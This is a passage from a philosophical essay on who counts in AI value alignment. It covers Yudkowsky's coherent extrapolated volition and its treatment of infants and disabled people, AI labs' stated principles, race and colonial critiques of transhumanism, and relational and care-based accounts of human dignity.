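So he left the decision to the extrapolated majority, without claiming to know what it would decide. The people of some future century might see nothing wrong with letting super-infants go their own way, or they might require every child to grow up before choosing what to become. He also imagined people who care so much about individual rights that they would give "infants and autistics their own private universes". If the majority came to agree with them, it would correct his mistake. But if he let each person's wishes rule separately and that turned out to be the mistake, nobody would have the authority to change the whole system.

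The argument is convincing for infants, because no sensible parent raises a baby according to what its present mind would want if it merely ran faster. It is less convincing for people with Alzheimer's disease, since someone who develops dementia at seventy has decades of earlier wishes. Yudkowsky lets the AI look back over the history of Fred's mind when he discusses Fred's hatred of Steve, and it could do the same here before consulting the other 95 per cent. Autism does not belong in the passage. Many autistic adults can say what they want, and Yudkowsky, who uses the word as shorthand for a mind cut off from everyone else, gives no reason to think that their extrapolated selves would be indifferent to other people.

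People in these groups are formally included in the base on the same terms as everyone else, and the majority can overrule anyone. But the essay treats them as the reason individual wishes cannot be the starting point, and it leaves others to decide what rescuing them would mean. That matters if disabled people disagree with the majority about whether they need rescuing. A firm, united minority might block a half-hearted majority under the rules on agreement, but Yudkowsky had already demoted those rules. A written list of rights would protect such a minority better. He refused to include one because he thought it would amount to taking over the world, and that if he wrote down ten rights he would get at least three wrong. He guessed that humanity would add its own bill of rights soon afterwards.

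### The authority of a smarter self

A reader asked Yudkowsky whether the wishes of a few unusually wise people might be a better guide than everyone's. He strongly disliked giving wiser people more weight because it "smacks of disenfranchisement", and he said programmers who chose the test of wisdom would be "taking over the world by proxy". He asked why, if even our best people are not good enough and need extrapolating, we should not extrapolate everyone, so on his view a more intelligent person has no greater claim than a less intelligent one.

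Within each person, however, the more intelligent version has authority over the actual one. Yudkowsky stretches "thought faster" to include thinking smarter, with more computing power or more neurons. This authority can be benign, as when Fred asks for the wrong box and the better-informed Fred overrules him to get something Fred already wants. People also have some control over how the AI extrapolates them, since it should count only the desires and parts of their personality they would want counted. And Yudkowsky warns people against doing any of this to one another. If a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", he writes, because people are too inclined to interfere in others' lives for those others' own good.

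The justification is hardest to apply to someone with a profound cognitive disability. Fred can recognise the smarter Fred's choice as his own once he sees the diamond, but a man who has never used language cannot follow an explanation and agree with it. By Yudkowsky's definition, hardly any of this man's extrapolated wishes could count as short-distance. Under the provisional rules, his enhanced self would have little power to ask for anything, although it could still object. A version of him with enough extra neurons to debate moral philosophy might also have little in common with him. The AI would learn what that imagined person wants, and it is unclear why those wants should bind the actual man. His existing attachments and pleasures look like better evidence of what is good for him.

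A comment on the Arbital page touches on this problem in answering an old objection to ideal advisers, that a perfect version of yourself might find your actual life so inferior that it would recommend death. The commenter proposes giving the ideal self only the knowledge and skills that the real person could acquire with enough time and resources. Such an adviser "wouldn't view us as disabled or hopeless, only misinformed". This may reassure people who could learn what the adviser knows, but it does nothing for those who could not. The commenter also assumes that an adviser who did see someone as disabled might also see them as hopeless.

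### A veto for the builders

The majority might also be callous. In 2004 Yudkowsky considered a world in which 80 per cent of people, even after extrapolation, cared only about themselves and voted to exclude the rest. He called this "a real possibility" but still refused to adjust the procedure to prevent it. Under his proposal, the programmers could stop the AI but not steer it. They might appoint a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no.

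Arbital adds a more elaborate safeguard. The AI first works out what everyone on Earth would want. It then extrapolates what the project's contributors would want, giving more weight to those who contributed more, and these extrapolated selves approve or reject the first result but cannot edit it. If they reject it, the AI works out again what everyone would want, leaving out any part of a person's decision-making that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if it had unchecked power. If the contributors' extrapolated selves reject the second result too, the AI shuts down. They may reject a result only if they judge it too horrible to allow, not just because they would prefer the fallback.

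In Arbital's example, this would stop a majority from enslaving artificial people. It also gives the project's backers a power nobody else has. An outcome that was dreadful for an uncontacted tribe but tolerable to the engineers and their funders could pass, because the tribe would have no veto.

The fallback excludes volitions for selfishness rather than low intelligence, so selfish geniuses would lose influence. But it could also affect the people Yudkowsky worried about in 2004. If an infant's extrapolated volition lacked moral and social complexity, it might fail a test of concern for others, and the AI would then discard it. That would be a strange result for a rule defended on Arbital as "poetic justice", since the infant has never treated anyone unjustly.

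Equal inclusion also fails to protect people if the method for combining their wishes is bad. One method that Arbital discusses, based on a proposal by Bostrom, has delegates for different views bargain in a kind of parliament. If the talks fail, a lottery makes one of them dictator. Thomas Cederborg pointed out that a few malicious people could exploit this. Suppose 1 per cent of participants want to create a hell for everyone else. Let a good future be worth +1 to an ordinary participant, hell −100, and an empty future 0. If every other winner would create a good future, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01, slightly worse than an empty future. The majority would therefore do better to give the 1 per cent all the world's resources in return for a promise not to build hell. Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, and doubted that humans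 at their present level of intelligence should try to implement CEV at all.

### Equal weight and its rivals

Another comment on the page questions whether one person, one vote is the natural rule. The commenter imagines a rich woman who wants votes weighted by people's present influence, a traditionalist who would count every human who has ever lived, and a mother of many children who would count future generations. Others might include every creature that an AI could extrapolate. None of these rules is obvious enough for everyone to settle on it.

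The commenter's main point is that equal weight may not keep the peace. CEV is partly meant to give people no reason to fight over the first superintelligence, but equal weight would drastically reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved, and they are the people best placed to wreck the agreement. If the goal is to avoid conflict, it might be more natural to give each person just enough influence to keep them from breaking the agreement. A richer future would ease the problem for people who only want comfortable lives, but many also care about what happens in the rest of the world, and those wishes conflict.

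I think that is right about bargaining, and it shows how little bargaining can do for the powerless.

If people were given weight only to keep them from defecting from an agreement, babies would get none, because they cannot defect. Equal weight for everyone therefore has to rest on the claim that ignoring people is unfair even when they can do nothing about it.

### A narrower base and a wider one

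Some of Yudkowsky's readers instead proposed that the AI extrapolate the wishes of a smaller group. One suggestion was to include only Nobel Prize winners, except those who won the Peace Prize. The argument is that scanning billions of brains might be impossible, and many people would refuse. A small, similar group would also have fewer conflicting wishes, so the AI would be more likely to find agreement. Supporters of this argument say the unfairness of excluding everyone else hardly matters when the whole future is at stake.

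The practical arguments have some force, but they support using a random sample of humanity just as much as a committee of laureates. Choosing the laureates requires the further assumption that brilliant scientists have better characters and more refined values than most people. The proposal contrasted them with a tribesman of low measured intelligence, who it said might reach their level after extrapolation but was a needless risk. Critics suspect AI-safety thought of ranking people by intellect, and this proposal does so. Other readers objected that winning a physics prize is no evidence of kindness, that laureates are an unrepresentative group with large egos, and that CEV already asks what people would want if they were smarter. Yudkowsky's remarks about disenfranchisement also count against the proposal.

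Supporters of a wider base argue that nobody would accept a version of CEV that consulted only men and trusted their better selves to look after women, even if those better selves might well do so. Consulting only humans leaves animals and future digital minds in the same position. They have more reason to worry than women would, because humans already inflict enormous suffering on farm animals for small benefits. A civilisation spreading through space could multiply such suffering by taking wildlife to other planets or running vast numbers of simulated minds. Supporters would therefore include every being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient.

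They would add new beings to the base only once those beings exist. Otherwise the AI could create huge numbers of digital minds with very easily satisfied wishes, and then serve those minds instead of everyone else.

The analogy exposes a weakness, since Arbital already grants that its first two reasons for excluding animals would also excuse a base of only the builders. But consulting animals is harder than protecting them. A squirrel has an obvious interest in avoiding pain, but the designers would largely have to invent an enhanced squirrel's opinion on the future of civilisation. A direct rule against causing suffering would protect the squirrel without their having to invent its opinion, although Yudkowsky would object to programmers writing any such rule in advance. The same difficulty arises with people who have profound cognitive disabilities. Anyone who thinks extrapolation makes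 no sense for the squirrel, because the result would no longer be a squirrel's wish, must explain why it makes sense for these people.

### What the laboratories promise

The companies now building advanced AI have also promised to serve everyone. OpenAI's 2018 charter states that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and that its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. Gioino (2026) reported in February that when the company restructured as a for-profit business, it dropped the references to safety from its mission statement but kept the promise to all of humanity. In April its chief executive published new principles. Euronews (2026) found that they gave AGI less prominence than the charter did, presenting it as one part of a wider roll-out of AI.

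The new text, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), is more specific about who decides. Altman writes that key decisions about AI should be made through democratic processes and according to egalitarian principles, "and not just made by AI labs". He also wants a future in which "everyone can have an excellent life". These are different promises, since a company could make everyone richer without consulting anyone, or hold a fair vote whose result left some people badly off. The principles do not specify which decisions would go to a vote or who could take part, so it is hard to tell whether OpenAI is keeping the first promise.

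OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, the philosopher Vallor calls this a "bait-and-switch". She argues that researchers used to aim for a machine equal to a human mind, and that OpenAI replaced this aim with one that excludes anything without a market price from the definition of intelligence. She asks whether people are less human or less intelligent if they spend the day on unpaid activities, such as playing with a child.

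At a conference in September 2023, Vallor had put a related question to Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who warns about losing control of "superhuman" AI. She asked how a machine without empathy or conscious self-reflection could be superhuman just because it solves problems faster. Bengio asked in reply whether she thought her brain was not a machine. Shocked, she concluded that they disagreed more about human beings than about computers. He later returned to her question in a more conciliatory tone, but she is still unsure what he believes.

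OpenAI's definition sets a threshold for machines and does not imply that a person who earns nothing is worth less. It also has a practical use, because a system that passed the threshold could put a great many people out of work whether or not it had feelings. Vallor makes a stronger point when she argues that people absorb such measures and apply them to themselves and each other. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), which classifies definitions of AGI, similarly finds that they present value-laden choices as technical ones, and calls for more people to help decide what future machines should be like.

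In her own alternative, Vallor describes what is most important about being human in terms of capacities, including self-reflection, empathy and moral intelligence. This is a far broader standard than paid work, but some people with profound cognitive disabilities lack several of these capacities, a difficulty she does not address. If the market is the wrong measure of a human being because it leaves people out, a richer list of abilities may be wrong for the same reason.

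Researchers who try to align AI systems with human values rarely say whose values they mean. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on the subject and finds that most do not define values. Many use people's preferences as a substitute, often recorded as choices between two answers. The review also criticizes companies for promising to benefit humanity without acknowledging how much human lives differ. The papers it covers date from 2016 to 2024 and cite at least one of four well-known works, most of them about training models on human feedback, so the review may overstate the field's reliance on preferences. It also cannot show whether practice has improved since 2024.

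In January 2026, Anthropic gave an unusually explicit answer in a document setting out the values it wants its Claude models to have. If there is a true ethics that binds all rational beings, Claude should follow it. If there isn't, Claude should follow any privileged "basin of consensus" that would emerge as humanity's different moral traditions developed in ways their followers endorsed. If neither exists, Claude should follow the document's own ideals of honesty, harmlessness and care for everyone affected, as people committed to those ideals would refine them.

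Anthropic's second option resembles Yudkowsky's CEV but would extrapolate traditions instead of individual minds. This avoids having to imagine what a baby would think with more neurons. But babies and people with profound cognitive disabilities do not develop these traditions, so they would enter the process only through what others believe is owed to them. Those beliefs may protect them well. Anthropic's list of considerations for Claude includes the protection of vulnerable groups and the welfare of all sentient beings.

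Anthropic also counts a seizure of power by any small group, including one made up of its own staff, among the worst possible catastrophes. It would rather keep something like today's balance of power than centralise the world, even around values it finds appealing, partly because it cares whether the process is fair and inclusive. For now, though, the company's official decision-making processes have the final say when Anthropic, its business customers and users disagree about what safety requires of Claude.

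## The race and colonial critique: one kind of human taken for all

Critics who start from race and colonial history suspect that transhumanism and AI safety rest on a narrow idea of what a person is, even if they count every living person. These critics draw mainly on the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argues in *Unsettling the Coloniality of Being/Power/Truth/Freedom* (2003) that Western thinkers mistook their own kind of human being for human beings in general. Wynter mentions AI only in passing and does not discuss transhumanism; later writers connected her argument to both.

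Every society, in Wynter's view, has a "descriptive statement" of the human, an account of what people are, what threatens them and how they should live. Its members experience this account as a fact about God or nature and forget that they made it themselves. Non-European societies do this too. A seventeenth-century Spanish missionary reported that people in the Congo thought the blackest skin the most beautiful, and that children there fled in horror from white visitors. Wynter argues that European Christians and their secular successors differed by presenting their own norm as valid for everybody while conquering much of the world. She calls the result "overrepresentation", meaning that one group's description of itself is taken for a description of the species. The figure it describes is "Man", whose interests are those of the Western and westernised middle classes, so whatever suits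 them looks like human progress.

### From Christian to breadwinner

In medieval western Europe, a proper human being was a Christian, a born sinner whom only the Church could redeem. Celibate clergy ranked above the laity, and heretics, pagans, Muslims and Jews were excluded. In the fifteenth century the Italian humanist Giovanni Pico della Mirandola rewrote the story of Adam. In his version Adam never falls, and God leaves him free to choose his own nature. He can sink to the level of the beasts by following his passions or rise towards the angels by using his reason. Wynter calls the figure that grew out of this story "Man1", a rational man who shows his reason by obeying the laws of the state.

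The new definition soon proved useful in the Americas. Popes had granted non-Christian lands to Christian kings, and theologians allowed the enslavement of people who had refused Christ. But the peoples of the Americas had never heard of Christ, so they could not have refused him. Spanish jurists tried to solve this problem with the Requirement, a proclamation that expeditions were to read aloud. Anyone who then rejected Christianity and Spanish rule became a lawful target. The Cenú people replied that the pope "must have been drunk" to give away what was not his. The Crown's advisers found a stronger justification in Aristotle's claim that some people are slaves by nature.

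Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda, the royal historian, defended that claim in the 1550s against the missionary Bartolomé de Las Casas. He wrote that Indigenous Americans were as inferior to Spaniards as children are to adults, and "almost as monkeys are to men". He took the Aztecs' human sacrifices as proof that they lacked natural reason. Las Casas answered that the Aztecs sincerely believed their gods were real and sacrificed innocent people for the good of the commonwealth. He called this "an error that has its origin in natural reason itself". Wynter judges that Sepúlveda's view won in practice. European thinkers placed "savage" Indians outside Man1 and enslaved Africans lower still. Within Europe, they placed the mad alongside these groups.

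From the end of the eighteenth century, a biological and economic model of the human being, which Wynter calls "Man2", replaced the earlier one. Thomas Malthus argued that population outruns food and that the state should leave the poor to the laws of nature. After Darwin, people could also explain wealth and rank as results of natural selection. The model human being was now a breadwinner or, ideally, an investor. This model excluded the colonised, with Africans and their descendants at the bottom, and the jobless poor of every country, all supposedly "dysselected by Evolution". Wynter sees modern talk of IQ as a successor to Sepúlveda's claim about differences in reason, and the eugenic sterilisation laws fit her account well.

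She credits the secular definitions of these periods with freeing physics, and later biology, from having to justify the social order, and she treats the resulting knowledge as valid for everyone. But she objects that people still attribute inequalities they created to evolution or the free market.

### The line moves up

Syed Mustafa Ali (2017), in *Transhumanism and/as Whiteness*, adds a further stage. He starts from the psychiatrist Frantz Fanon's image of a "line of the human", which he explains in a later paper, *AI and/as Racialised Political Theology* (Ali, 2024). White colonisers drew this line with themselves above it as fully human and everyone else below it as less than human. Anti-colonial and anti-racist movements have since won much of the recognition that colonisers withheld. Ali argues that a new line is now appearing higher up, between human beings, who include everyone once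 thought subhuman, and transhumans, who are European and white, so the old hierarchy remains even though everyone has moved up.

Ali calls this repetition "algorithmic racism". The algorithm is a metaphor for a procedure that Europeans have run repeatedly with new inputs, first religion, then philosophy, biology and culture. The term does not refer to biased software. Ali also notes that transhumanists commonly trace their idea of the human to Renaissance and Enlightenment thought. Pico's Adam, who may become whatever he chooses, looks like an early transhumanist.

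The argument doesn't assume that anyone is racist. If enhancement were expensive, the rich got it first, and law or custom then gave more weight to the interests of enhanced people, those who had only just won equality would lose it again. Bostrom's account of posthuman status leaves open the possibility of giving them that extra weight. But the division between enhanced and unenhanced people would track wealth at least as closely as race, since a rich family in Lagos could afford enhancement while a poor white family in Ohio could not. This fits Wynter's account better than Ali's, because Wynter's Man is defined by class as well as race.

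Ali's evidence that the people above the line are white comes mostly from the movement's membership. In a 2013 survey that he cites in *Muslim, Not Supermuslim* (2024), 85.4 per cent of transhumanists described themselves as white, 3.3 per cent as Asian, 1.0 per cent as black and 10.0 per cent as of multiple races. Such a group may well overlook things that matter to other people, but the figures don't measure what its members believe. In another survey, only 35 per cent of left-leaning "technoprogressives" called themselves anti-racist, though Ali admits that it is unclear what they took the word to mean. He also notes that Bostrom condemns both enslavement and the racist eugenics programmes of the twentieth century.

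### Existential risk and "White Crisis"

Ali (2019), in *“White Crisis” and/as “Existential Risk”*, regards transhumanism and talk of existential risk, including warnings that AI could destroy humanity, as a technological response to a new "White Crisis". By this he means a situation in which non-white people increasingly challenge white dominance and white people feel threatened. Lothrop Stoddard's *The Rising Tide of Color* (1920), which warned of a danger to white world supremacy, came out of an earlier crisis. Ali counts the election of Donald Trump and Britain's vote to leave the European Union as more open responses to the new one. He suggests that when people speak of the end of the world, we should think of the particular world order that European conquest created after 1492.

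Ali supports this partly with a history of ideas. Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century monk, expected history to culminate in a spiritual age, and he identified the Muslim ruler Saladin as an Antichrist figure. Columbus held similar views and wanted to liberate Jerusalem. Several historians see Joachim's ideas reflected in modern hopes of living on as pure information. Ali infers that Western visions of the end have long included a non-Christian enemy. He also looks at who is now cast as the rescuer, citing the British edition of *WIRED*, which in 2017 pictured six "Earth's Guardians", all of them white Europeans.

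Ali hedged these claims at first. In 2019 he called existential-risk talk a strategy, "albeit perhaps merely rhetorical", for keeping white dominance. He also said that White Crisis contributes to transhumanism and makes it more urgent, but is not its only cause. By 2024 he was less cautious about the technology itself, writing that "we should be thinking about AI as white supremacy."

### Why robots are white

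In *The Whiteness of AI*, Cave and Dihal (2020) examined humanoid robots, chatbots and voice assistants, stock images, and film and television. They ran two Google image searches in April 2020 through an anonymous browser. Among the top results for "artificial intelligence", two pictures showed human hands and two showed humanoid robots, and all four were white. Adding the word "robot" produced an even larger white majority. On screen, white actors played the Terminator, RoboCop and the replicants of *Blade Runner*. Cave and Dihal also repeat a story about an employee developing Apple's voice assistant Siri, who asked whether it would handle African American English. His boss replied that Apple's products were "for the premium market".

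They also cite experiments showing that people see race in machines. Christoph Bartneck and colleagues coloured pictures of a small robot to match human skin tones and asked participants what race it was. Between 53 and 70 per cent chose the race that matched the colour, though they could have answered that the question did not apply. In a video game where the task was to shoot only armed targets, players showed much the same bias against black robots as earlier players had shown against black men.

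Cave and Dihal think intelligent machines are often portrayed as white partly because white designers treat white as the default. They find this explanation insufficient because the industries that produce these portrayals have often given aliens the features of other races, as with Ming the Merciless, the East Asian villain of *Flash Gordon*. They argue that white audiences expect a machine with intelligence, professional skill and power to be white because they associate those qualities with white people. They also suggest that white robot servants let these audiences imagine a life of leisure without the women of colour who now do much of the domestic work.

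The skew is real, but these explanations for it are less certain. White actors have played most leading roles in Hollywood, so one would need to know whether film-makers cast AI characters as white more often than other characters, such as surgeons or spies. White plastic is also a common finish for household appliances, so its use on robots may not be related to race. A few selected examples of aliens show that film-makers can do otherwise, but not how often they do. Cave and Dihal describe their methods as qualitative and ask for further investigation. They also name recent exceptions, the series *Westworld* and *Humans*, whose androids have a mix of skin tones.

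In response, Park's *More than Skin Deep* (2021) asked for more attention to gender and to the many forms that whiteness takes. Cave and Dihal replied in *Race and AI* that portrayals can be varied without being diverse. They argue that whiteness's "claim to universal humanity" lets white people and white-looking machines play almost any part, while people of colour get a few stereotyped ones. This is Wynter's overrepresentation applied to casting. In *Ex Machina* (2014), for example, the Asian-looking android Kyoko is a silent servant.

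Quillette's *The White of the AI* (2021) rejected the whole approach, arguing that the essence of AI is the automation of mathematics and logic. This does not rebut Cave and Dihal, who are writing about how people picture AI. The argument is stronger against Ali's later claim that AI is itself white supremacy, although critics could still ask who decides what to automate and for whose benefit.

### A transhumanism from Islamic sources

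A version of transhumanism argued from Islamic thought should be hard to reconcile with the claim that transhumanism is a white and Western project. Roy Jackson, who writes on the philosophy of religion, proposed such a version in *Muslim and Supermuslim* (2020). He thinks Muslims have contributed "very little" to the debate because they look to the Qur'an, the sayings of the Prophet and Islamic law for rulings on what is permitted. Following the scholar Shahab Ahmed, he treats Islamic philosophy, theology and poetry as sources of authority too, and as a better guide to what human beings might become.

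Jackson draws on Sufi writers, who describe a "Perfect Human", and on the poet and philosopher Muhammad Iqbal, who described a self that is always creating itself. He drafts four affirmations for a future Muslim transhumanist association. They would commit its members to work against pain, poverty, injustice and death, and to use technology to move towards perfectibility with the Prophet Muhammad as their example. He also rejects the idea that Islam and transhumanism must clash. But he concedes that it would be hard to find an Islamic justification for the possible extinction of present-day humanity, and he asks whether he has pushed his analogies too far.

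This proposal is serious because it gives Muslims a say in what the future should be like and starts from an ideal of perfection older than the Enlightenment. But Ali rejects it. His theological objection is that Sufis seek an inward transformation in relation to God, which no implant or gene therapy can supply. He adds that Jackson makes Iqbal too much like Nietzsche by neglecting Iqbal's other influences. His political objection is that Jackson is assimilating Islam to a white project, whether he means to or not. When Jackson writes that "we want Islam to be taken seriously", Ali asks by whom, if not by transhumanists. He also points out that Jackson barely discusses race and thinks the word "Man" can readily stand for "Muslim".

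The theological objection is strong, and Jackson partly concedes it when he doubts his own analogies. The political objection is harder to assess because it is unclear what could count against it. Ali calls non-white transhumanists, such as those in India, "the exception that proves the rule", and compares them to speakers of regional dialects of a white language. On this view, low Muslim participation shows that transhumanism is white, while higher participation would only show assimilation. Ali does look forward to Islamic futures, "technological and otherwise", so a fairer test would be whether Muslims can set the aims of a technology and refuse those they dislike. He also accuses Jackson of finding parallels by ignoring historical context, but he relies on parallels across eight centuries himself when he traces a line from Joachim of Fiore to AI.

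### What would count as evidence

The critique includes claims about history, about what transhumanists and AI-safety writers now assume, and about their motives. Someone can accept the historical claim without accepting the others.

The historical claim is well supported, since Sepúlveda put his ranking in writing and later officials sterilised people on the basis of a similar one. It would be weaker if conquerors and slaveholders had rarely appealed to differences in reason. But Wynter's material raises a doubt about cause and effect. Christians seized land and enslaved people on religious grounds before they turned to Aristotle, and King Ferdinand asked his jurists for new arguments because he wanted to rule without depending on the pope. Las Casas accused Sepúlveda of listening to men who needed an excuse for robbery and murder. This suggests that people who wanted land and labour adopted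 whichever definition of the human served them. Wynter believes almost the reverse, that the economic system exists to sustain the definition. If she is wrong, a better definition would have protected the victims less than she hopes.

Evidence about present assumptions has to come from what people write and build, and so far it is mixed. Yudkowsky's proposal gives an uncontacted tribe the same standing as a software engineer, which counts against the charge that AI-safety writers mistake the Western middle class for humanity. But OpenAI measures general intelligence by "economically valuable work", a standard that fits Wynter's figure of the breadwinner, though the company applies it only to machines. If a fair sample of safety research gave proper weight to the values and troubles of people outside the Western middle class, the charge would fail. A content analysis of this kind is a better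 test of Wynter's thesis than a count of white people at a conference.

Ali's claim about motives is his weakest. He quotes no transhumanist who fears white decline, and he has no evidence that people with this fear are more drawn to transhumanism or more worried about AI. It would count against him if concern about AI rose with advances in computing rather than with racial conflict, or if equally well-informed people of every race were equally worried. He could answer that he is describing effects, not motives, but then he would have to show that talk of existential risk helps preserve white dominance, for instance by drawing money away from work against racial injustice. No discovery about motives would settle whether AI is dangerous, and a machine that killed everyone would kill people on both sides of Fanon's line.

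### Was the ideal sound?

A universalist can accept the whole history and still hold that all human beings are of equal worth, and that Europeans who enslaved others failed to apply a sound ideal. The case of Las Casas seems to support this view. He believed that his Christianity was true for everyone, and he used it against his own countrymen. He had also proposed bringing enslaved Africans to the Caribbean to replace Indigenous labourers, believing that traders had acquired them lawfully. When he learned that they had not, he bitterly repented, apparently without needing a new principle, and he doubted that ignorance and good intentions would excuse him before God.

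But his principle allowed slavery as long as the owner had a "just title", and learning more about the traders could not have corrected that. The critics reply to the universalist that the exclusion was often part of the ideal itself. Sepúlveda, too, appealed to a natural law that supposedly bound all nations, and he judged by European customs who obeyed it. Counting more people as human does not help much if they must first show that they resemble those already counted. Wynter writes that under the present definition non-Western people can at best become "honorary humans", as she thinks the Japanese have.

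The critics also need a universal standard. Calling Sepúlveda's law parochial implies that he wronged people who deserved better, wherever they lived and whatever they believed. Wynter herself wants to secure the well-being of "the human species itself". So the universalist is right about equality, but Wynter has a good case against any test of humanity that people drew up by looking at themselves. Possible remedies are to drop such tests or to let other people help write the standard, perhaps starting from African accounts of personhood. The Transhumanist Declaration refers to "all people around the globe", but Wynter's question is whether those people had any say in what counts as an improvement.

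## Equal worth without a test of ability

Every list of essential human abilities seems to leave somebody out, and according to Wynter, the people who write the list rarely exclude themselves. Some philosophers and theologians have therefore looked for a basis other than ability. Kittay traces equal worth to the care people give one another, many African philosophers trace personhood to community, and the Catholic Church traces human dignity to God. A 2006 United Nations treaty requires states to treat disabled people as equals before the law. Most of these positions are versions of the membership view. The philosopher Peter Singer challenges them by asking why a human being should count for more than an animal with the same abilities.

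### Worth that comes from care

Kittay's daughter Sesha cannot speak, walk unaided, or wash and dress herself. At 32 she moved into a small group home. The director was dismayed to see Sesha in her wheelchair on the way back from the bathroom, wrapped only in a towel, in a corridor where male residents and staff might pass, and insisted on converting an equipment room at the back of the house into a more private bedroom. In *Equality, Dignity and Disability*, Kittay asks what the director was protecting. Sesha may have disliked being seen but had no way to complain, or she may have grown used to other people handling her body. In either case the director could claim to respect what Sesha would want. But if Sesha cannot feel that kind of embarrassment at all, either she had no dignity to protect or dignity does not depend on the ability to choose.

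Kittay takes the second view, and she doubts that a more generous list of abilities would help. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum lists capabilities for a dignified human life, including play and the use of the senses as well as political activity and practical reasoning. Nussbaum allows no trade-offs between them, so Sesha falls short, and Nussbaum calls such a life tragic. Kittay replies that Sesha's life is full of love, laughter, music and good food. She thinks any norm of human functioning will exclude somebody if dignity depends on it.

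Kittay looks for dignity in relationships rather than in abilities. Nobody survives infancy without care, and a good carer puts the other person's needs before her own, often without pay or thanks. Kittay argues that only someone with value of their own is worth such devotion. She also thinks that care passes the carer's worth on to the person cared for, so anyone who harms a child also wrongs the mother. This is how she understands the saying that we are all "some mother's child". She uses "mother" for anyone, male or female, who takes responsibility for a dependent person and treats that person's well-being as bound up with their own.

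Kittay holds that care both responds to a worth that is already there and creates it. These claims are in tension, because worth that is already there does not have care as its source, while if care creates worth, a person for whom nobody cares has none. Kittay accepts a harsh consequence in one extreme case. An infant whom nobody in the community would have looked after does not yet have equal dignity, she writes, although it may share in the dignity of humans as a group. An infant abandoned in our own society does have equal dignity, because other people would have taken it in.

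This makes a baby's standing depend on how kind the neighbours are, which is hard to accept when the baby has nobody else. Vehmas and Curtis (2017), in *Profound Intellectual Disability and the Bestowment View of Moral Status*, also argue that relationships can confer moral status, which raises a similar worry because people might withdraw the status they have bestowed. Kittay gives a better answer elsewhere, in a passage that Martinič (2025) quotes in *Evaluation of Eva Feder Kittay's Framework on Cognitive Disabilities and Moral Status*. She describes a social relation as a place in a web of social practices, which need not involve continuing contact between conscious people, so an orphan is still somebody's child. Kittay (2021), in *Why Human Difference is Critical to a Conception of Moral Standing*, goes further, arguing that being born of two human beings, in a condition that supports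 life, is enough for full moral status. This protects people with no family, but this criterion no longer includes care, so she needs another reason why human birth matters.

### Real people and philosophers' examples

Carlson objects that philosophers often mention intellectually disabled people to prove something about animals or the limits of personhood. In her 2009 book *The Faces of Intellectual Disability*, which Tremain reviewed for the journal *Hypatia*, Carlson writes that such people serve as "disembodied thought-experiments".

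In a later article on teaching philosophy, Carlson argues that philosophers have constructed a figure, "the severely cognitively disabled", who need not resemble any living person. She borrows the idea from Michel Foucault, who claimed that the prison and the "delinquent" appeared together. She calls the underlying prejudice "cognitive ableism", which favours people with certain cognitive abilities or the potential for them. Academics may be especially prone to it. She quotes Chris Gabbard, an English professor with a disabled son, who observes that academics advance their careers by showing how clever they are.

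Kittay reports that Sesha forms deep attachments to her family and long-standing carers, is shy with strangers, and has "a special fondness for good-looking men", so she does not fit the stereotype of an unresponsive patient. Carlson wants philosophy students to read such accounts, but she does not treat relatives as infallible. Many disabled campaigners are wary of parents and professionals who speak for them, because people claiming to protect them have so often excluded them.

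Philosophers can defend their examples as deliberate simplifications. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on cognitive disability stipulates a definition of the group it discusses and does not assume that any particular person belongs to it. Carlson's criticism doesn't refute such an argument, because imaginary cases can test a principle. But it does mean that nobody should apply the conclusion to a real patient without good evidence about that patient. Carlson has practical reasons to insist on this, since she thinks some proposals for rationing treatment during the COVID-19 pandemic devalued disabled people's lives.

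### Ubuntu and the person who fails

Ubuntu is a sub-Saharan African philosophy often summed up in the saying that a person is a person through other persons. *From Rationality to Relationality* (Mhlambi, 2020) uses Ubuntu to argue that the harms AI causes, especially through automated decisions, violate this relational personhood. Mhlambi thinks AI's development has depended on a traditional Western view that rationality makes someone a person. If faulty software cut off a man's welfare payments, an individualist might count only him as a victim, whereas a believer in Ubuntu would also count the damage to his dependants and to his ties with his neighbours.

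This also matters for privacy. The usual rule lets each person decide what happens to their own data, but a woman who sends her DNA to a company also reveals something about her brothers and sisters. The University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) explains that, under relational approaches, individuals cannot fully exercise data rights alone. Ubuntu is only one of these approaches, so a reader could accept the conclusion about data without accepting Ubuntu's account of persons.

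Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, finds the individualist picture in the datasets that AI systems learn from. ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled images, had 2,833 subcategories of "person", and one label for a young man drinking beer was "alcoholic". The label is a good example of a careless moral judgement presented as a neutral description. It is weaker evidence that the dataset's makers held a particular theory of the self, since an individualist would also have good reason to object to it.

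A relational theory can also exclude people, and could exclude as many as a test of reason. The Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti argued in 1984 that in African thought the community defines who is a person, and that being born human is not enough. Horsthemke, in *African communalism, persons, and the case of non-human animals*, explains that for Menkiti people acquire personhood over time, as they gain moral maturity, seniority and agency. Menkiti accepted that some people could fail to acquire it. A child would then be less of a person than an elder, and someone with a profound cognitive disability might never become a person.

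Menkiti may have been describing moral achievement rather than deciding who has rights, much as Bostrom separates dignity as a status from dignity as an excellence. If so, a child who is not yet a person in Menkiti's sense may still have full moral status, but the child's protection must come from something other than that kind of personhood.

The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye concluded that personhood rests on what someone already is, not on anything they gain later, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Akan Philosophy of the Person*. He argued that people acquire habits, character and social position, but there must already be a person to acquire them. Speakers of Akan, a language of Ghana, say that some people are not persons, but Gyekye took this as a moral judgement on their conduct. Jecker and Atuire, in *Personhood*, try to combine African and Western thought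 in a theory they call "Emergent Personhood".

The same question applies to Mhlambi's proposal. Wright (2020), summarising the paper, writes that how someone endeavours "to emphasise the relationality between humans" marks them as a person. If so, people who cannot make that effort are still at risk. Ubuntu protects them better if being in relationships with others is enough, even if they cannot help maintain those relationships.

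### Dignity as a gift, and equality in law

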